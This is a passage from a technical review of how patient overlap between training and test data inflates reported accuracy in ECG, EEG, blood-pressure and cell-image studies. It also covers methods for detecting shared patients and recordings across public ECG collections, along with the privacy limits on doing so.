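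The macro-F1 is low mainly because the system does poorly on the rare classes. One version, with a macro-F1 of 0.588, had an F1 of 0.39 for supraventricular beats and 0.07 for fusion beats. It labelled 64% of the supraventricular beats and 91% of the fusion beats as normal. An accuracy of 95% on DS2 is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect these arrhythmias in new patients.

Some older studies report far better patient-wise results. Mousavi and colleagues' 2018 network, which processes sequences of beats, had an accuracy of 99.92% under a random split and 99.53% on DS2. For supraventricular beats on DS2, its recall was 88.9% and its precision 92.6%, for an F1 of 0.91. The DS2 test left out fusion beats, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.39 for supraventricular beats. Both systems also have access to neighbouring beats. The 2018 result needs independent replication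 before it can be used as a benchmark.

DS2 also has only 22 recordings, which is few for testing performance on new people. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.583 to 0.603 for their best macro-F1. An interval this narrow suggests that they resampled individual beats, of which DS2 has almost 50,000. An interval based on the recordings would probably be much wider, because a few patients can determine the score for a rare class.

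Performance can also fall sharply on another database. When Li and colleagues trained their system on MIT-BIH and tested it on a sample of INCART beats, micro-F1 was 0.554, compared with 0.979 when they trained it on other INCART patients. The two databases differ in equipment, leads and mix of beats, so a patient-wise score on one does not show how well a model will work at another hospital.

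## Inflation measured in EEG, blood-pressure and medical-image studies

Researchers have also tested models with and without shared patients on brain recordings and microscope images, and blood-pressure benchmarks separate the two kinds of test. Most of the comparisons use EEG. An EEG lasts minutes or hours, and researchers usually cut it into segments of a few seconds to get enough training examples. Splitting the segments at random therefore puts nearly every person in both the training and test sets.

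### Alzheimer's disease and seizures

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, took two neural networks from published studies that had used record-wise splits. They scored each network under both kinds of split, without tuning it or changing its design.

The first network had to detect Alzheimer's disease. The data came from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's and 49 who reported memory problems but showed no impairment when tested. Each five-minute recording, made with eyes open, gave up to 150 two-second segments. Accuracy was 99.8% under the record-wise split and 53.0% under the patient-wise split, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the patient-wise figure runs from 43.1% to 64.8%, so the inflation could be about 35 to 57 percentage points.

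The people with Alzheimer's were on average ten years older than the others (73.9 against 63.9), so a network could have beaten chance on new people just by detecting signs of age in the EEG. This network did not clearly beat chance on new people, and nearly all of its apparent skill came from recognising people who were also in the training data.

The second network was trained to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients. Brookshire and colleagues cut all the seizure data, about 47 minutes, and an equal amount of seizure-free data into 1.5-second segments. Accuracy was 79.1% under the record-wise split and 65.1% under the patient-wise split. The gap is smaller than for Alzheimer's disease, probably because every patient has both seizure and seizure-free segments.

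Shared patients may not account for all 14 points. The data contain 47 seizures, which average about a minute and 40 segments each. A random split puts segments from the same seizure in both the training and test data, so the network can match a test segment to others from that seizure. Timing may also inflate the result, because the seizure-free segments come from the beginning of each patient's recordings. If a patient's signal drifts over the hours, for example because the electrodes dry out, the network can learn to label that patient's early signal seizure-free.

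Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed how 63 studies published since 2018 had split their data. All 63 had applied deep learning to EEG to identify a neurological or psychiatric condition. The researchers classed 39 as splitting by segment, 17 as splitting by person and three as doing both, while four descriptions were unclear. Some of the 39 trained a separate model for each patient, which can be a fair test of a device that will be calibrated to its user, so the number of faulty tests is somewhat lower than 39.

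### Replication in two more disorders

Two studies from autumn 2026 repeated the comparison with other conditions and models. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used two public datasets. One contains recordings of 121 children aged 7 to 12, 61 of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), made while they counted cartoon characters. The other contains two-minute resting recordings of 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. Aggul trained the same kind of random forest on both, with 252 features per two-second segment, mostly signal strength in different frequency bands.

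The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50% on this measure even when one group is larger than the other.

| Dataset | Segments | Balanced accuracy, record-wise | Balanced accuracy, patient-wise | AUROC, record-wise | AUROC, patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 15,014 | 95.59% | 60.98% | 0.996 | 0.663 |
| Parkinson's disease | 17,056 | 92.02% | 56.17% | 0.994 | 0.675 |

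The inflation is about 35 points in both datasets, although they differ in age group, disorder, equipment and what people did during the recording. Aggul had also rescaled every channel to the same mean and spread within each person. This removed overall signal strength as a clue to identity, but the forest could still distinguish people by other features of their signals.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the Parkinson's data because two thirds of the participants have the disease. The forest reached 68.0% on new people, but a model that labelled everybody as diseased would reach about 67%.

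The record-wise scores benefit from overlapping segments as well as shared patients. Successive segments overlap by half, so each one shares a second of signal with the segment before it and a second with the segment after it. Under Aggul's random 80/20 split, at least one of these neighbours is in the training set for 96% of test segments (1 − 0.2²). For 64% (0.8²), both are, so the forest has already trained on all of the signal in the test segment. The two designs also used slightly different shares of the data for training, because the patient-wise test was an eight-fold cross-validation, but this is unlikely to matter much.

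The patient-wise ADHD score is uncertain. Each fold tested about 15 children, and balanced accuracy varied between folds with a standard deviation of 15 points. Aggul calculated confidence intervals for the neural networks in the study by resampling people instead of segments. The best network for ADHD had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on new children, with an interval from 65.6% to 80.4%. Each child has about 124 segments, so treating segments as independent would make the interval roughly eleven times too narrow.

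### Six models on the same children

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, used the same 121 children. They cut the recordings into 4,173 non-overlapping four-second segments, about 35 per child, and scored six models with ten-fold cross-validation under both splits. The first three models in the table used 95 features, the signal strength in five frequency bands at each of 19 electrodes. The last three were neural networks that learned from the signal itself. The LSTM processes the signal step by step, the convolutional network slides small filters along it, and the hybrid does both.

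| Model | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, patient-wise | Gap (points) | AUROC, record-wise | AUROC, patient-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hybrid network | 72.5% | 65.7% | 6.9 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LSTM | 65.3% | 61.6% | 3.7 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
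| Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for the convolutional network or the LSTM. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that hand-made frequency features are highly vulnerable to patient overlap, while convolutional networks that learn from the raw signal generalise across people.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The convolutional network's patient-wise accuracy varied so much between folds that an inflation of nearly ten points would also fit the data. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and the confidence intervals (0.76 to 0.82 and 0.69 to 0.75) do not overlap. Shared patients therefore probably did help the network, but the effect is hard to see in accuracy at a single threshold. The LSTM is a better example of no clear difference, but it learned little under either split.

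Convolutional networks are not generally immune to this inflation. The one that Brookshire and colleagues tested on Alzheimer's disease also used the raw signal, and its accuracy was inflated by 47 percentage points. It had up to 150 segments per person, compared with about 35 for Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's network. It also trained for a fixed 70 rounds, whereas Geethapriya and Pattabiraman stopped training when the loss on a validation set of separate children no longer improved. Stopping there may have kept their network from memorising individual children. This explanation is untested, but a developer could easily check it by training the same network with and without early stopping.

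The choice of split also changes which model looks best. The support vector machine beats the convolutional network by about 15 points in record-wise accuracy, but the network leads by seven points on new children. That lead depends on the threshold, since the two models have the same AUROC. The network flags 88% of the ADHD segments but also wrongly flags 47% of the others.

The two 2026 studies share their participants, so their random forests can be compared. On new children, accuracy was similar, at 62.4% in Aggul's study and 65.1% in Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's. Under record-wise splits, it was 96.0% and 86.3%. The extra ten points in Aggul's study probably come from overlapping segments, together with the larger number of segments and features. How the researchers segmented the recordings therefore affected the inflation much more than the patient-wise accuracy.

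### A dementia archive without patient numbers

CAUEEG is a public collection of 1,379 EEGs from 1,155 patients of a hospital in Seoul. It has no patient identifiers, so researchers cannot split the data by patient themselves. For the dementia task, the curators provide one list of test recordings that excludes patients who also appear in the training set.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* used this list to drop 65 of 237 test recordings. The task was to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia. To compare conventional EEG features with REVE, a network pretrained on more than 60,000 hours of EEG, the study trained a logistic-regression classifier on each. The table compares the result on the remaining recordings with results from two tests in which patients could overlap. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the three diagnoses.

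| Test | Recordings scored | Conventional features | REVE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation by recording | 1,187 | 0.720 | 0.528 | 0.192 |
| Fixed split, overlap included | 237 | – | – | about 0.20 |
| Fixed split, overlap removed | 172 | 0.717 | 0.565 | 0.151 |

Conventional features outscored the pretrained network, REVE, in every row, so patient overlap does not explain their advantage. The individual scores also show no sign of general inflation, because the conventional features scored almost the same in the cross-validation as on the recordings without overlap, and REVE scored lower in the cross-validation.

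The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. On the 172 recordings, the 95% intervals run from 0.656 to 0.775 for the conventional features and from 0.508 to 0.625 for REVE. According to the study, these intervals treat recordings as independent, although some patients may have several. The five-point fall in the lead after removing the overlap also applies to one fixed split, so it does not set an upper limit on the inflation in the cross-validation, which used other training and test sets.

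CAUEEG also provides a check on the earlier limits for the share of test recordings that come from patients in the training set. For 1,379 recordings from 1,155 patients and an 80/20 split, the formula gives 16% to 26%. The curators' list removes 27%, which is slightly higher. This is unsurprising, because the dementia task uses only some of the recordings, and patients with suspected dementia may return more often than others.

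### One child with two case numbers

A split that looks patient-wise can also contain overlap. The CHB-MIT database, a standard resource for seizure detection, holds EEGs of children with epilepsy at Boston Children's Hospital in 24 folders, named chb01 to chb24. The folders cover only 23 children, because chb21 is a later recording of the child in chb01, but researchers often treat each folder as a separate patient. The CAUEEG study, which also used this database, merged the two folders before splitting.

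A researcher who tests on one folder at a time and trains on the other 23 will have this child in both the training and test data in two of the 24 rounds. If the overlap raised accuracy by 20 points in each of those rounds, the average over all rounds would rise by 20 × 2/24, or about 1.7 points. This effect is small, but it is easy to avoid and could matter when comparing two models that differ by a point or two. The MIT-BIH database has a similar overlap, with two recordings from one person.

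The study also took its seizure-free segments from the same recordings as the seizures. This gave a model less opportunity to tell the two apart by differences between recording sessions, which was one of the shortcuts available in Brookshire and colleagues' experiment.

### Blood pressure from the pulse wave

A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical recording of the pulse. A sensor shines light into the skin and measures how the amount of blood there changes with each heartbeat. Many research groups want to estimate blood pressure from this wave, so that a watch or finger clip could replace the inflatable cuff. This is difficult because the wave isn't recorded in units of pressure, and its height and shape also depend on the skin, the stiffness of the arteries and how firmly the sensor presses on the skin.

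A model can easily learn to recognise who is wearing the sensor, and a person's typical pressure is already a good estimate of their pressure at any moment. Suppose, for illustration, that people's average pressures differ with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit) and that each person's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The table shows the root-mean-square error of three guesses that ignore the pulse wave.

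| Guess | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The average of all people | √(15² + 8²) = 17 mmHg |
| One earlier reading from the same person | √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 mmHg |
| The average of many earlier readings from that person | 8 mmHg |

A model that identifies the wearer and always outputs that person's average blood pressure has less than half the error of one that outputs the population average for everyone. Its estimates also have a correlation of 15/17 = 0.88 with the true pressures across all people, which looks impressive in a scatter plot, but they would not change if someone's pressure rose by 30 mmHg.

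Benchmarks now separate testing on people who are also in the training data from testing on new people. PulseDB contains pulse waves with simultaneous pressure readings from inside an artery, drawn from two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and VitalDB. *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (2025) reports that it covers 5,361 people and describes two kinds of subset: "Calib", in which each person contributes data to both the training and the test set, and "CalibFree", in which nobody appears in both.

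The Calib subset imitates a device that the user first calibrates with a cuff, so the same people can legitimately appear in its training and test data, as long as the calibration data come before the test data.

The 2025 study split its validation sets from the training data the same way as its test sets, so validation and training data shared people in Calib but not in CalibFree. This avoids the problem in Cavallo and colleagues' autism experiment, where settings chosen on children in the training data worked badly for new children.

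Each kind of score should be compared with its own baseline. Continuing the example, suppose a calibrated model has an error of 7 mmHg and a calibration-free model has an error of 14 mmHg. The calibrated model's error is half as large, but it improves on the person's own average by only 1 mmHg. The calibration-free model improves by 3 mmHg on the population average, which is the best guess available for a new patient. If a developer advertised the 7 mmHg error for a device used without calibration, the advertised error would be half the real one.

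These baselines depend on the population in the dataset. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) also tests models with and without calibration, but on healthy adults with normal, stable pressure, selected from the same two hospital databases. In such a group, people's averages might differ by only 6 mmHg, and each person's readings might vary by 5 mmHg. Predicting the population average for everyone then gives an error of √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 mmHg, so a calibration-free model with an error of 8 mmHg does no better than that, although the same error would be excellent in the earlier example.

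The 2026 benchmark also gives the models age, sex and body mass index. These can help with new people because they predict part of the difference between people's averages. If they explained a third of that variance in the first example, a guess based on them alone would have an error of √(150 + 64) = 14.6 mmHg instead of 17. A calibration-free score of about 14 could therefore come mostly from estimating a person's average pressure from traits like these. That is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the model can follow a change in pressure.

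To tell whether a model does more than repeat a person's usual blood pressure, researchers need to look at periods when the pressure is changing. The usual value is a poor guess at such times, so a model that only repeats it should do badly. *Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) uses PulseDB training and test sets that share no people and counts the ten-second segments that fall in unstable intervals. PulseDB may still be somewhat too easy, because its curators discarded every segment in which the pulse wave and the arterial pressure had a correlation below 0.9.

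### Leukaemia cells under the microscope

In medical imaging, the segments are usually slices of a scan or, in blood tests, images of single cells. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) uses C-NMC 2019, a public collection of white blood cell images for telling leukaemia cells from normal ones. The labelled training data contain 10,661 images from 73 people, about 146 per person.

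Albzour used a fixed network, already trained on everyday photographs, to turn each image into 1,280 numbers, and then trained two classifiers on those numbers. One was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and the other was a support vector machine. The images, features, settings and number of folds were the same under both splits, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons available. The last column gives both methods' scores on 1,867 images from 28 other people, which Albzour kept for a final test.

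| Classifier | AUROC, record-wise | AUROC, patient-wise | AUROC, 28 further people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.744 |
| Support vector machine | 0.916 | 0.878 | 0.781 |

Patient overlap inflated the AUROC of both classifiers by 0.039 (calculated before rounding). Albzour considers this estimate conservative because a network trained on the cell images themselves could also memorise each person's staining and cell texture. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

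The drop from the patient-wise cross-validation to the final test is much larger, 0.136 for LightGBM and 0.097 for the support vector machine. Patient overlap cannot be the cause, because none of the 28 people in the final test were in the training data. The laboratory may have prepared or photographed the two groups' cells differently, and 28 people are few enough for chance to matter. When Albzour resampled these people instead of their images, the interval for the study's best model, which had an AUROC of about 0.88, was 0.767 to 0.934.

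Albzour also compares these results with earlier studies of the same collection. Those that split the images at random report accuracies of up to 97.9%, while two that used the official test set report F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.90, close to the 0.87 of Albzour's best model. The higher figures are consistent with inflation from random splitting, but the studies also used different models, so the gap between the two groups does not measure the inflation.

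### Why the gaps differ in size

The table lists the paired results, except those for the LSTM and the hybrid network. Its last column shows what share of the errors on new patients disappears when the test patients are also in the training set. For example, the Alzheimer's network misclassified 47.0% of segments from new people and 0.2% of segments from people in its training set, so more than 99% of its errors disappeared. For the AUROC, an error is a pair of images ranked in the wrong order.

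| Task | Source | People | Model | Record-wise | Patient-wise | Inflation | Errors that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (accuracy) | Brookshire and colleagues | 98 | Convolutional network | 99.8% | 53.0% | 46.8 points | >99% |
| Parkinson's disease (balanced accuracy) | Aggul | 149 | Random forest | 92.02% | 56.17% | 35.85 points | 82% |
| ADHD, overlapping segments (balanced accuracy) | Aggul | 121 | Random forest | 95.59% | 60.98% | 34.61 points | 89% |
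| ADHD (accuracy) | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | 121 | Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 points | 71% |
| ADHD (accuracy) | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | 121 | Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 points | 61% |
| Seizures (accuracy) | Brookshire and colleagues | 14 | Convolutional network | 79.1% | 65.1% | 14.0 points | 40% |
| ADHD (accuracy) | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | 121 | Logistic regression | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 points | 35% |
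| ADHD (accuracy) | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | 121 | Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 points | 9% |
| Leukaemia cells (AUROC) | Albzour | 73 | LightGBM | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.039 | 33% |
| Leukaemia cells (AUROC) | Albzour | 73 | Support vector machine | 0.916 | 0.878 | 0.039 | 32% |

Inflation is largest where each person has one fixed diagnosis and the model does poorly on new people, because it can then correct many errors by recognising patients. The leukaemia classifiers already had an AUC of 0.88 on new people, so overlap could add at most 0.12. It removed about the same share of their errors as it did for logistic regression in the ADHD data, where the inflation was 14 points.

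The seizure-detection study has the fewest people in the table, which should make them the easiest to recognise, but its inflation is well below that of the Alzheimer's network. The changing labels are the most likely reason. The other studies include 73 to 149 people, too narrow a range to show how inflation depends on the number of people.

Inflation depends heavily on the model, even on identical data. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's study used the same 95 features from the same children for two models, and inflation was 24 points for the support vector machine and 14 for logistic regression. Logistic regression can only add up weighted features, so it is less able to store a separate answer for each child. Simple models also gained least in Roth's experiments on duplicated rows.

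The CAUEEG study has much less patient overlap than the others. It averaged all segments of a recording before splitting, so each recording is a single example, and only about a quarter of the test recordings come from patients who are also in the training set, compared with practically every test example in the other studies. By the earlier inflation formula, even a 20-point accuracy gap between seen and unseen patients would add only about five points to CAUEEG's reported accuracy.

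These figures are probably not typical of published EEG studies. Brookshire and colleagues chose networks from papers that had used record-wise splits, and Aggul built the overlapping test as a demonstration. If a paper reports only a record-wise score, that score could be inflated by 20 or more points, but readers can't use the table to calculate a correction because the inflation ranged from 2.5 to 34.6 points among the ADHD models alone.

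## Finding the same patient within and across ECG collections

Researchers can keep a patient's recordings on one side of a split only if they know which recordings belong to that patient. Many public ECG collections leave out patient numbers, so researchers have to look for shared patients in other ways. The table lists the main methods, from easiest to hardest. A copy is an ECG that appears twice, possibly with one version shortened, filtered or converted.

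| Method | What it requires | Exact copies | Altered copies | Different recordings of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare patient numbers | The same numbering on both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare hashed personal details | Names and birth dates at both hospitals | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Compare file hashes | The files | Yes | No | No |
| Correlate the signals | The signals | Yes | Usually | No |
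| Search with an identification network | The signals and a trained network | Yes | Usually | Some |

### Patient numbers

When both sides of a split use the same patient numbering, researchers can check that no patient number appears on both. They can also use the numbers to estimate how much overlap a random split would cause. In the Boston archive of Gow and colleagues, 92.8% of the ECGs come from patients with more than one, and one patient has 260. Based on the archive's counts of ECGs per patient and the earlier formula, about 91% of test recordings in a random 80/20 split would have another recording from the same patient in training. The totals alone could only narrow that share to between 80% and 100%.

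A hospital sometimes gives one person two patient numbers, such as when a patient arrives unconscious and staff open a new file. Staff may merge the files later, but a dataset extracted before then still contains both numbers. Researchers can ask the hospital for its list of merged numbers and replace each retired number with the current one before they split the data. They should repeat this until no numbers change, because staff may have merged some files more than once. Mistakenly merging two people's files does little harm here, because it puts both people on the same side of the split.

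ECGBench, a software library with an index of 64 public ECG datasets, documents similar problems in published data. One dataset has 53 ECGs from a study of MRI scanners, whose file names number subjects separately for each scanner. Subject 01 in one scanner is therefore a different person from subject 01 in another, and some people have numbers for more than one scanner. ECGBench's developer compared sex, age, weight and height, and found that the 29 numbered subjects were 26 people.

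A search for shared recording numbers may find none because of a formatting error. For example, the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation database has a recording named 00735. Common data software reads this name as the number 735, which no longer matches 00735.

### Hashed personal details

Two hospitals number their patients independently, so to find patients they share, they have to compare details such as names and birth dates. Privacy rules usually prevent them from exchanging these openly, but they can agree on a secret key and use it to turn each person's details into a hash, a fixed-length code that is practically impossible to reverse. The same details and key always produce the same code, so the hospitals can look for codes that appear in both lists. Without a secret key, anyone with the lists could identify patients by hashing many likely names and birth dates and checking for matching codes.

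A single different letter produces a completely different code. Hospitals therefore standardise spellings and date formats first, but they will still miss some matches. Suppose that when two hospitals hold records of the same person, the first name, surname and birth date each agree 97% of the time, with independent errors. All three agree for 0.97³ ≈ 91% of people, so an exact comparison misses about 9%.

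The hospitals could also hash each pair of details and accept a match on any pair. This would reduce the misses to 0.3% but produce more false matches. Two women called Maria Garcia, for example, would count as the same person even if their birth dates differed. Public ECG collections contain no names, so only the hospitals that supplied the recordings can use this method.

### Copied recordings

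Researchers can also hash a whole file. Two files with the same hash are practically certain to be identical, even if their names differ. ECGBench's developer compared the hashes published with the 2020 and 2021 data from the PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition on medical signals, and found that all 43,101 ECGs from 2020 are also in the 2021 set. The 2017 data include a folder called "validation" whose 300 recordings are exact copies of training recordings, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model works on new recordings.

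Hashing whole files can miss a copied ECG, because changing one byte changes the hash. In a sleep study from Dublin, two patients' files contain the same ECG but differ in four bytes that give the start time. Hashing only the signal reveals the copy. The study also recorded each patient with a second device on the same night. The heart rate in the copied ECG has a correlation of 0.940 with one patient's second recording and 0.01 with the other's, which shows whose ECG it is.

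Even a hash of the signal fails to match a copy if someone has changed the sampling rate, filtered the signal or cut out a section. The organisers of the 2025 PhysioNet Challenge made such copies by adding noise, applying filters and changing sampling rates, which increased one group of validation recordings from 1,419 to 37,779 (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025, *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*).

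Researchers can find altered copies by comparing the signals themselves:

1. Convert both signals to the same sampling rate.
2. Apply the same filter to both, to remove slow drift and high-frequency noise.
3. Select the same lead by name. The order of the leads differs between collections, so the fifth lead is aVF in the Boston archive but aVL in most others.
4. Slide one signal along the other and calculate their correlation at each position. Keep the highest value.

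The correlation at a lag of k samples is

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σ (yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ)² )

where x and y are the two signals, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and the sums cover the stretch where the signals overlap. A value very close to 1 over a long stretch indicates a copy. The Apnea-ECG database, a German collection of overnight recordings, has two such pairs. One recording is a copy of another shifted by 40 seconds, and a second pair has a shift of 80 seconds. At 100 samples per second, these copies appear at lags of 4,000 and 8,000 samples. Without the lag, the heartbeats would not line up and the correlation would be low.

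Recordings can also match perfectly because they share a signal that isn't a heartbeat. Every file in the Dublin study begins with at least 67 seconds of the same calibration signal, so comparing only the first minute would make all 25 patients look like one person. Researchers should also exclude flat leads, which are identical in everybody. ECGBench's *PhysioNet CinC Challenge 2021* counts 1,531 ECGs in which at least one lead is zero throughout.

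Researchers can save computation by comparing signals only between recordings whose other details match. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* searched the ECGs from Shandong Provincial Hospital in China for recordings with the same patient number, age, sex, diagnoses, date and length. It found 144 ECGs with such a duplicate, and 132 of these also had identical signals.

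### Different recordings of one person

Signal correlation cannot reliably match ECGs from separate sessions because the intervals between heartbeats differ, but researchers can compare the shape of a typical beat instead. ECGBench describes a dataset without patient numbers that contains seven recordings from five women with epilepsy. Its developer calculated a median beat for each recording and compared all 21 pairs. The beats in three recordings matched closely, with correlations of up to 0.9989, while the highest correlation between different women was 0.85. Counting those three recordings as one woman's gave five patients, which matched the number in the original paper. However, a large collection has many more pairs, and some beats from different patients will look almost as similar.

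Personal details can also identify people in a small collection. Apnea-ECG has 70 recordings and no patient numbers, but it gives each participant's age, sex, height and weight. There are 32 different combinations of these details, which matches the stated number of participants. ECGBench counts 30 people, presumably because the two pairs of copied recordings link groups whose details differ. By this count, 18 people have recordings in both the training and test sets of the competition for which the data were published. They account for 49 of the 70 recordings.

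Age and sex alone would be much less useful in the 2021 Challenge data. With about 90 possible ages and two sexes, the 88,253 ECGs would average roughly 490 for each combination of age and sex.

Researchers can use a network trained to recognise people from their ECGs to search larger collections. The network gives similar outputs for ECGs from the same person, so they can look for the training recording whose output is nearest to that of each test recording. Some recording will always be nearest, even if the test patient is absent from the training data, so they must also decide how close two outputs must be to count as a match. Macierzanka and colleagues' search among 20,000 ECGs, described earlier, found the correct match 40% of the time, but the collection always contained one.

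Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, included people who had no match. They combined five public databases covering 106 people, according to their table (the abstract says 109), and cut the recordings into eight-second segments. Their network assigned each segment to one of the people it was trained to recognise, or to "unknown" if its confidence was too low.

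The paper's main result is an accuracy of 85%, close to the 86% it reports when everyone in the test is also in the training data. Accuracy was 74% when some people were unknown. At the threshold Wang and colleagues recommend, the network wrongly matched 15.6% of unknown people and missed 12.8% of known ones.

These error rates are only a rough guide. Another table in the paper lists them as 12% and 18%. Both errors also fall as the confidence threshold rises, whereas a stricter threshold would normally reduce false matches but increase misses. The test was also probably easier than a search across hospital visits. The databases have few repeat recordings, so a known person's training and test segments appear to come mostly from the same recording, with the same electrodes and background noise.

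Even with these error rates, most matches would be false if few patients were shared. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients are also in the training data. The network would correctly flag at most 44 of them and wrongly flag 148 of the other 950, so at most 23% of the patients it flagged would be shared.

### False matches among two billion pairs

The problem is worse when researchers compare every possible pair. Comparing 20,000 test recordings with 100,000 training recordings produces two billion pairs. A method that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people would produce about 2,000 false matches. If there were 500 true pairs and the method found 80% of them, only 400 of its 2,400 matches (17%) would be correct.

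An error rate of one in a million is far lower than current networks have demonstrated. Macierzanka and colleagues' network was wrong for 8.3% of pairs. If it wrongly matched ECGs from different patients at that rate, it would produce about 166 million false matches. Researchers can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold, but they will then miss more true pairs.

Showing that the error rate is so low also takes a lot of data. If a method makes no errors in n independent tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The researchers would therefore need to test three million pairs of different people and find no false matches. About 2,450 people with one recording each provide that many pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because each recording appears in 2,449 of them, so even this test would leave some doubt.

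Researchers can reduce false matches by comparing only recordings from people of the same sex and a compatible age. If this left one pair in 50, 40 million pairs would remain, with 40 false matches at the same error rate. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because ECGs from people of the same age and sex are more likely to look alike. The rule also misses pairs with incorrect details, such as the two copied Apnea-ECG recordings that list contradictory information about the same person.

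### Privacy and data-use agreements

A search for shared patients can also reveal who they are. Wang and colleagues call this kind of matching a linkage attack. Someone with a named person's ECG could match it to an anonymous research recording and learn the diagnosis attached to that recording. Matching two anonymous recordings does not directly reveal a name, but it combines what both collections contain about the person.

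Data-use agreements for health records commonly forbid attempts to identify people. Searching for overlap between two anonymous collections may count as such an attempt, depending on the wording, so researchers should check the terms and ask the data provider before starting. Looking for exact copies is less intrusive than training a network to recognise people, because an exact copy adds no new recording of the person.

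Some access agreements also limit what researchers can publish about a split. ECGBench publishes lists of training and test recordings for most of its datasets, but not for the Boston archive of Gow and colleagues, because ECGBench's developer treats the archive's patient and recording numbers as data covered by the access agreement. ECGBench instead provides software that recreates the same split on an approved user's own copy.

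The hospital or data provider can often avoid the conflict by doing the matching itself, as Johnson and colleagues did for their reduced version of MIMIC-III.

### Known relations between public ECG collections

Two collections can come from the same hospital without sharing any recordings. They can also share patients but no recordings, if the same people had ECGs on different occasions. Two collections that contain the same recording must share at least one patient. The table lists what is known about recordings, sources and patients separately.

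| Collections | Shared recordings | Common source | Shared patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB and PTB-XL | None | One long-term German project | Unknown |
| CPSC and CPSC-Extra | None known | One Chinese competition in 2018 | Unknown |
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo | None known | Two Chinese hospitals, published together | Unknown |
| PhysioNet Challenge 2020 and 2021 | All 43,101 from 2020 | The same public collections | Proven |
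| QT Database and six older databases | 100 of 105 QT recordings | The older databases | Proven |
| BUT PDB and three older databases | All 50 BUT PDB recordings | The older databases | Proven |

The QT Database and BUT PDB contain newly labelled excerpts from older recordings. BUT PDB, which Maršánová, Nemcova and colleagues (2021) describe in *Brno University of Technology ECG Signal Database with Annotations of P Wave*, has 50 two-minute excerpts from the Long Term AF Database, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and the MIT-BIH Supraventricular Arrhythmia Database. The excerpts are numbered 01 to 50, so their names do not show which recordings they came from. A researcher who trains on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and tests on BUT PDB may therefore unknowingly test on heartbeats that were also in the training data.

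ECGBench labels two datasets "shares records" if they have recordings in common. It marks the overlap "verified" if ECGBench's developer checked it against the data files, and "unverified" if it is based on documentation alone. An unverified overlap can still be almost certain. For example, the overlap between PTB-XL+ and PTB-XL is marked unverified, but PTB-XL+ consists of extra measurements for PTB-XL recordings and identifies them by their original numbers.

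For other datasets, the overlap is unknown. ECGBench lists a set of 334 ECGs from Ningbo First Hospital separately from the 34,905 Ningbo recordings in the larger release, and notes that nobody has confirmed whether any appear in both. The smaller set has 2,000 samples per second and the larger one 500, so researchers would have to compare the signals rather than file hashes to find shared recordings.

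Two collections may overlap even when there is no warning. ECGBench's index has no entry for BUT PDB, so users get no warning about that overlap. Collections can also share patients without sharing recordings. ECGBench's developer compared the signals in CODE-15% and CODE-test, two collections from the same Brazilian telehealth network, and found no recording in both. CODE-test has no patient numbers, so this comparison cannot show whether any patient has different ECGs in each.

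### The PhysioNet Challenge 2021 data

The 2021 Challenge data combine eight collections and contain no patient identifiers. The organisers also renamed recordings, which makes many of the overlaps with the original collections invisible from the names. ECGBench gives these sources:

| Part of the Challenge data | ECGs | Separate publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo | 34,905 | Joint Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo release |
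| PTB-XL | 21,837 | PTB-XL version 1.0.1, complete |
| Georgia | 10,344 | None |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | 10,247 | Joint release with Ningbo |
| CPSC | 6,877 | CPSC 2018 training set |
| CPSC-Extra | 3,453 | None |
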